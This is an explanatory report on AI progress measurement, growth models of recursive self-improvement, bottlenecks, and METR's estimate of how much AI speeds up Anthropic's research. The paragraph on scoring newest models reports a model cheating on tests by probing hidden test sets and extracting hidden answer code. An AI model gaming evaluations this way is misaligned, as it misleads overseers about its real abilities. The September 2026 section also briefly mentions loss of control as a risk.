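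The choice of scale also matters. The size of an ECI point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, much as the size of an IQ point does, and another reasonable scale could stretch some parts of the line and compress others. METR's hours are easier to interpret. The two measures agree closely, but they are not independent, because both rely heavily on programming and cover many of the same AI systems. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

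METR's figures for individual models can be very uncertain because it has so few long tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model would be no better than Opus 4.5 at the low end of that range, and its horizon would be twelve times as long at the high end. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The trend is more reliable than any one model's result because it draws on many models, but the newest results strongly influence the most recent doubling time.

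METR also tests models with its own software for running agents. A post called *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that this leaves out Claude Code and Codex, commercial programs that connect models to a programmer's files and tools. The post attributes much of the improvement that software engineers noticed during 2025 to such programs. If so, METR's figures understate what users could do by the end of that year.

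Cheating also makes the newest models harder to score. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. When a model can pass a task by cheating, a longer horizon may partly reflect greater skill at cheating.

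The most serious limitation is the choice of tasks. All three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can mark answers in these subjects, which also makes it easy to train models on them, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused on performance under such restrictions. But there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so a real change might have gone undetected.

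METR's original tasks varied in how closely they resembled ordinary, messy work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model completed more than 30% of the messier half. That was a fair criticism of treating the headline horizon as a description of a programmer's everyday work. But low scores provide little evidence about the trend, since a model can start from a low score and still improve quickly.

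### Test scores and ordinary work

AI companies have begun to publish how their agents perform on real research tasks, and the agents do much worse than one would expect from the ECI. Naam calculates that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The 80% horizons inferred from the ECI are about 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

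Some of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the field might be up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects vague instructions, unfamiliar code and the other difficulties that test designers remove.

Agents are getting better at this work too. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The length of task they could complete only 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

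Naam looked at the 80% horizon instead and found that it grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. The two results are compatible, because agents can become much better at long tasks while still making too many mistakes on short ones. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which makes any comparison over time uncertain.

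Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. This shows that ECI scores are a poor guide to whether a model can replace an employee, though a test at a single date can't measure how fast models are improving.

The economic evidence is mixed. Benjamin Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. People used AI for about 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with the 4% that most forecasters had expected. But Todd also notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Customers are clearly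 paying for something useful, though companies need time to reorganise their work, so national statistics would probably not yet show a change in the pace of AI development that began in 2024.

### Why progress sped up

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the best-supported explanation for the speedup. The first models trained heavily this way, o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024, and models without such training have improved much more slowly since. The gains have also been largest where answers are easy to check, as one would expect if this training had caused them.

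Epoch AI's original break date of April 2024 doesn't fit this explanation well, since it is five months before the first reasoning models. But the date may be imprecise. If progress jumped suddenly later in the year, a trend line with only one bend would have to start rising faster before the jump in order to fit the data after it.

Bigger training runs seem to have mattered less at first. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) attributed that year's gains largely to new training methods. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since January. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest chat model so far, but without reasoning training. It scores 137 on the ECI, five points below the version of o1 released two months earlier.

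The effect of more compute at run time is harder to separate from that of training. A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens while working through a problem, and each one takes computation. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months, so trends over time can't show how much each contributed. The methods also depend on each other, because the extra tokens would help less if reinforcement learning hadn't taught the model to use them well.

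Spending is a plausible cause of the more recent gains, but the evidence is contested. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of a further acceleration at Anthropic since late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead attributes most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. METR said it was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, but warned that the earlier period it used for comparison may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

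## Why might AI that does AI research speed up its own progress?

AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress because each improvement would make it a better researcher. But discoveries usually get harder to find as a field advances, and AI research needs compute, data and time. Progress would keep accelerating only if the gains in AI's research ability outweighed these obstacles. The available evidence suggests that AI's contribution to its own development is growing but does not yet outweigh the rising difficulty. The estimates behind this conclusion are rough, and a modest change in their assumptions can reverse it.

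### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
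5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left the fourth step implicit. That step is the weakest, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. If the first successor is 10% more capable than the original, and each later step adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20%, no matter how many steps follow.

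The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that an intelligence explosion follows if a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also listed what could prevent it, including diminishing returns, disasters and a deliberate decision not to build such systems.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a system's speed of improvement as "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the amount of skilled work that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Optimisation power could rise quickly once the system does most of the work of improving itself, but if recalcitrance rises just as quickly, progress does not accelerate.

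### A growth model of the loop

Economists have a model of research that gives Bostrom's ratio a form they can compare with data. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and several authors have since applied it to AI:

g = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, usually its efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much of the same AI work. R is research effort, and g is the growth rate of A.

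The number λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 52% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A slows progress by about 29% unless research effort grows.

With human researchers only, progress slows down unless companies keep hiring. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Whenever A doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. With suitable units, the formula becomes:

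g = A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if the returns parameter, r = λ/β, is greater than 1, because the AI workforce then grows faster than its work gets harder. The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the last. If β is 0.8 and λ stays the same, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

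| λ | β | r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2 months | 0.5 months | 23 months |

When r is just above 1, progress speeds up gradually. In the row with an r of 1.2, software has to become about a thousand times as efficient before progress is twice as fast, which takes almost four years. The value of r shows only whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ were 1.2 and β were 1.0, r would still be 1.2, but progress would be twice as fast after five doublings of efficiency instead of ten.

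When r is above 1, the formula's doubling times shrink so fast that A becomes infinite at a finite date, after about seven and a half years in the row with an r of 1.2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers use the formula for the early part of the curve and assume that some limit takes over later. Ord also shows that if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, growth is still faster than exponential but A stays finite at every future date, though it soon becomes enormous.

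### A large speed-up without lasting acceleration

Progress can speed up greatly even when r is below 1, because replacing human researchers with AI could increase research effort all at once. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so r is 0.75, and automation increases effective research effort 100-fold. The growth rate then rises about 16-fold, since 100^0.6 is about 16, and the next doubling takes less than 12 days instead of six months.

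Each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The first ten still take less than eight months in total, compared with five years at the old pace. Progress slows to the old pace after about twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement, a little over three years from the start. The software might reach a physical limit before then. The jump would also be less abrupt if companies automated research gradually.

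Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could run AI agents equivalent to about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate starts from the number of tokens those chips can generate, roughly 10 trillion a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million, and uncertainty in the token count widens this to between 2 million and 200 million.

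This calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than current models, and that the company would use all of its capacity for research. It also estimates only the number of workers, not how much progress they would make. Economists have tested the growth model on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether a single value of λ still applies when the workforce grows a thousandfold.

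### Is the loop already strong enough?

Any technology that helps to improve itself has a feedback loop, so a loop alone doesn't show that progress will accelerate. People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill explain in a METR note that some mean any feedback from AI to its own development, while others mean growth faster than exponential or development without people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they and seven other economists therefore asked more precisely when AI progress would accelerate with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

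Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a diagram with arrows from inputs to outputs. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable models, which then contribute more to research.

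To find the strength of the route through AI capability, the economists multiply the elasticities along it. Then they add the direct effect. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

For example, if a 1% improvement in algorithms makes models 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%, the route through AI contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect is also 0.4, the total is 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1, so progress slows down. The threshold is 1 because a constant percentage growth rate requires the flow of improvements to grow exactly as fast as the stock. In the simple growth model, the direct effect is 1 − β and the route through AI contributes λ, so the condition for progress to speed up is again that λ exceeds β.

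Nobody has measured all these elasticities, so Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three quantities that researchers can at least estimate:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming that both have roughly tripled each year, the return is 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures AI capability, a doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research effort for progress to sustain its pace. The threshold is therefore about 15% more research effort per ECI point.

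Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Evidence from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, staff surveyed by Anthropic estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would have taken roughly a tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and conclude that AI progress has not yet reached that threshold. But they think the feedback is getting stronger and could cross it soon.

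Cunningham and Whitfill call this calibration "very loose". Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. With tenfold growth, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But total research effort may have more than tripled each year, which would make the return lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

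Even a loop above the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, but no further gains would be possible. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

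The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become very good at tasks with clear scores, such as making training code faster, without becoming much better at ordinary office work. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy changed slowly. This might not bring AGI much closer, unless the narrow system discovered a method that let models learn new kinds of work more efficiently.

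### Delays, limits and several laboratories

The economists' condition leaves out the time between an improvement and its effect on later research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to a similar model. He defines a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease:

reproduction number = χa / σ

Here, a is how much a gain in AI research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that potential gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If the full expression is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, and if it is below 1, the effects fade.

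If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, the reproduction number is 0.75. A company that got better at checking and using its AI's ideas might raise χ to 0.8, which would raise the number to 1.2 and take it past the threshold without a more capable model. When no gains are lost and there is no delay, Burtsev's number equals r in the simple growth model.

The delay limits how fast improvements can build on each other. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a development cycle of six months, a small advantage can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much research the company does in between. Ord reaches the related conclusion that progress can't become infinite at a finite date unless the "generation time", the time the feedback loop takes to go round once, shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes three months, there are only four a year, no matter how much better each one is.

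Burtsev illustrates the possible effect of feedback with a scenario in which AGI would take 24 years without it. He assumes that AGI lies 50% of the way to the limit of current research methods and superintelligence 80%, that progress gets harder near the limit, and that the delay is six months.

| Feedback strength (a) | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
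| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev had no data from which to estimate a and chose its values to show different kinds of growth, so these are not forecasts. The useful result is that feedback shortens the later period much more than the earlier one, because its effects accumulate. With a at 0.5, AGI comes more than two and a half years earlier even though the reproduction number never reaches 1.

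Labs also learn from each other. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also passes improvements worth 0.4 to the other. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so their progress accelerates even though neither lab could sustain this alone. Measurements inside a single lab could miss this effect.

### Ideas may get harder too quickly

In most fields, researchers have had to work harder and harder to maintain the same rate of progress. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this in computer chips, agriculture and drug development. If AI research follows the same pattern, a growing AI workforce might only keep progress from slowing.

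Progress could keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, because the AI workforce could grow much faster than any human one. Whether it does depends on r, the returns to research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for Epoch AI in 2025 from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues, but the 90% ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last range is entirely above 1.

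Cunningham and colleagues cite 2025 work on this question by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson as evidence that past software progress would not have accelerated with a fixed amount of research labour. This is compatible with an r above 1, because such a value produces acceleration only when better software also adds research labour.

Chan and colleagues calculate what the Epoch AI estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. They average the estimates for the three areas, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the last, and progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

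This result depends heavily on the two averages. With the earlier values of 0.6 and 0.5, a tenfold speed-up would take about five years and 33 doublings, which would make software roughly ten billion times as efficient. That may not be possible. A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Reducing λ to 1 and leaving β unchanged would put r just below 1. But Ho and Whitfill estimated λ and β from the same data, so a lower λ would probably come with a different β.

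The history is hard to interpret. Compute grew rapidly while researchers were making their discoveries, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimated r too high. But most estimates leave out gains from training after pretraining and from better tools for agents, which could make r too low. Counting the people who publish papers is also a crude measure of research effort.

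### Fixed compute may limit research

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development. If AI provides millions of researchers but no additional chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments.

Economists often represent this problem with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights on research labour L and compute K, it is:

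output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/s

The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When s is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2 / (1/L + 1/K). If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. If only labour then increases, output rises to 1.8 when labour reaches 10 and 1.98 when labour reaches 100, and it can't more than double however much labour is added.

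The table shows how much this ceiling depends on s when compute stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Any value below 1 eventually stops an acceleration that relies on labour alone. But when compute is a bottleneck, the effect of automation still depends on how high the ceiling is. A twofold ceiling on the speed-up would make the effect modest, while a sixteenfold ceiling would allow several years of progress in a few months.

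In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies' spending responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. Their results were inconclusive and depend on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms don't remove this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the largest training runs by the same proportion.

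Defenders of the argument reply that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. AI systems doing research might also choose their experiments more carefully, make better predictions from the results, or find improvements by reasoning alone. But some discoveries seem to work only at a large scale, and small experiments would miss them.

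Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress since 2012 had helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters with an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. But companies may have developed algorithms for large models because they expected to have more chips. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that need less of it.

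In practice, compute also grows, and the world's stock of AI chips has increased about 3.3-fold a year. More capable AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips, which adds another feedback loop. This loop is slower because new data centres and chip factories take years to build. Local opposition can also delay them, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

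### More agents may add less and less

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already improving itself, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than explosive. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that agents are good at improving one measurable score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in the same model. Most of the difficulty in later training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

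Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents can usefully work on one problem. Copies of similar models tend to suggest similar solutions, and somebody still has to decide what each agent should do. A researcher can direct three or four agents, and some can direct thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. People will also keep deciding, for some time, which of a company's projects get scarce compute.

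He illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If workers can share a fraction p of a job among n of them, the whole job gets faster by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a job can be split among workers, ten workers can do the job about 5 times as fast as one, and a hundred can do it about 9 times as fast. Adding more workers can't make it more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before.

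The ceiling depends on the share of work that AI can't do, and that share may shrink. If it falls from 10% to 1%, the ceiling rises from a tenfold to a hundredfold speedup. Davidson and colleagues found that research on software and hardware together could in principle accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks, if AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The shortage of people to direct agents would also matter less if agents could direct each other. Lambert expects agents to have the same trouble doing this as people do, but he doesn't measure how soon it would arise.

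His argument about diminishing returns has some experimental support. METR compared people and AI agents at making NanoGPT, a small language model, train faster. People's work cost about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. METR based the agents' progress curve on a single run, and a more capable model might have kept improving, but spending more on the same agent clearly worked less well than hiring more people.

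Lambert thinks AGI is possible despite this friction. He allows that AI could soon replace most remote workers in many tasks, which he calls an incredible milestone, but he doubts that such AI would then set off a rapid takeoff. New kinds of breakthroughs, such as models that keep learning after deployment, might still depend on the intuition of a few people.

### Data and experiments take time

Adding more researchers can't quickly produce more of the human writing that models train on. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems partly avoids this limit, because the models generate their own training material. It can also work for parts of AI research, since an agent can change code and test whether a model trains faster. It is much harder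 to apply to biology, where the answer may depend on a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. Scarce data could therefore also limit an acceleration to a narrow range of fields.

Large training runs can take three months or more. AI can prepare the next run while it waits, but it can't see the results until the current run finishes. Developers can reduce the delay by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by using a more efficient method to reach the same capability in less time. A change that makes a model cheaper to run can also help AI researchers almost immediately. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these measures could reduce the delay.

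### The September 2026 warning

Chan and colleagues published their paper in late September 2026. More than twenty people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reported. The support of people who run AI research matters because they can see evidence that outsiders can't. Their support does not establish the value of r, which the paper takes from the same uncertain public estimates that everyone else uses.

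The signatories use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI would compress years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a much stronger definition, in which AI capability becomes infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues think AI companies are on course to automate most of their research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion, although a large one-off jump in research effort could also compress years into months.

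The signatories mainly worry about how little time people would have to react. AI could make it easier to design a dangerous virus long before factories could produce enough vaccine. Developers might lose control of systems they no longer understood well, and a small lead could give one company or country overwhelming power. The signatories also acknowledge that superhuman AI might remain limited to a few subjects for some time, and that experiments and supply chains could slow the effects elsewhere.

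They ask governments to prepare before an explosion begins, with emergency plans and ways to slow or pause automated research. They also want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Economists need those spending figures to estimate r properly, but companies have published almost nothing about what they spend on running these systems.

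## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

The best outside estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, mostly because of its own use of AI. METR published this estimate on 5 November 2026 after working with the company for eleven weeks. The figure is very uncertain, most of the evidence behind it is not public, and OpenAI has found a much smaller change in how fast its own models improve. Many researchers now get far more done with AI, but a laboratory's overall progress speeds up much less than its employees feel their own work does.

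### What METR did at Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined figures that AI companies usually keep secret, such as the scores of unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

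METR worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld information it considered too sensitive.

Unreleased models' scores matter because a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it. Anthropic had three recent unreleased models, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training ended between July and October. To compare such models with public ones, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to them.

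### The estimate and its range

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years between October 2023 and October 2025.

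The true uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption determines how many points a model gains by solving harder problems. With other assumptions, METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

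The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
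| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's analyses under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, Infobae reports. Those models also help show whether Anthropic's progress jumped once or became lastingly faster. With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same pace. The unreleased models stayed on the faster trend, which made a lasting change more plausible.

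METR's overall judgement, which was not unanimous, rests partly on evidence that it could not publish. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later increase look larger. For example, if Anthropic's models improved by 12 points a year before October 2025 and by 22.8 points a year afterwards, their rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold. But if the company's normal rate was 15 points a year, the real speed-up was only about 1.5-fold.

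### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The first alternative explanation METR considered was training compute. Anthropic uses far more compute than it did a year ago, but its compute was also growing before October 2025. If steady growth in compute produces steady progress, compute can explain faster progress only if its growth has accelerated. After examining the company's figures, METR was confident that compute was not the cause.

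It is harder to separate AI's contribution from the staff's. METR had data on headcount and which employees were responsible for which advances. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the case against the other explanations, which is that a burst of hiring, a large new data set or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. This is a good argument against a single event. A new data set can improve the next model, but the company would need more such gains to keep improving at twice the old pace. The argument is weaker against continued hiring.

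METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the speed-up in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. Its figure of about 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

Even if 80% is right, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, not twice as fast. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so the rate without AI would be 1.2, and 2 / 1.2 is about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also derive 1.7 from METR's figures, and the result led them to move their forecasts much earlier. By the same calculation, AI would speed up progress about 1.2-fold if the total speed-up were 1.3-fold, and about 2.1-fold if the total were threefold.

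So far AI has mainly helped people do research. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon.

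METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A doubled pace also does not show that progress has become self-sustaining, since Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout.

### Why twelvefold productivity does not mean twelvefold progress

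Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal polls in October, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees voted by adding emoji to a Slack message, which takes almost no thought. Their answers also concern their own work, not the company's progress.

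Taken literally, a twelvefold productivity gain would mean that Anthropic's staff did a year's work every month. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain could mean. On that reading, AI would be worth as much to Anthropic as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post's author considered even this very unlikely.

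People who say AI makes part of their job ten times faster may be right, but their research as a whole can speed up much less. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 50 of which are coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 5 hours. The other work still takes 50, so the project takes 55 hours and goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

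| Share of the work that is coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |

To make the whole project twelve times as fast, AI would have to remove about 92% of the working time. Researchers spend some of that time deciding what to try and some of it waiting. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run to finish.

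Researchers write more code when it becomes easier to produce, so their mix of work changes. The table doesn't account for this change. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies a large gain in research, though certainly not an eightfold one.

Kwa gives an extreme example. Suppose research always needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time. If coding became instant, researchers could spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much of it, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests either that the extra code is useful in its own right or that a lot of it is wasted.

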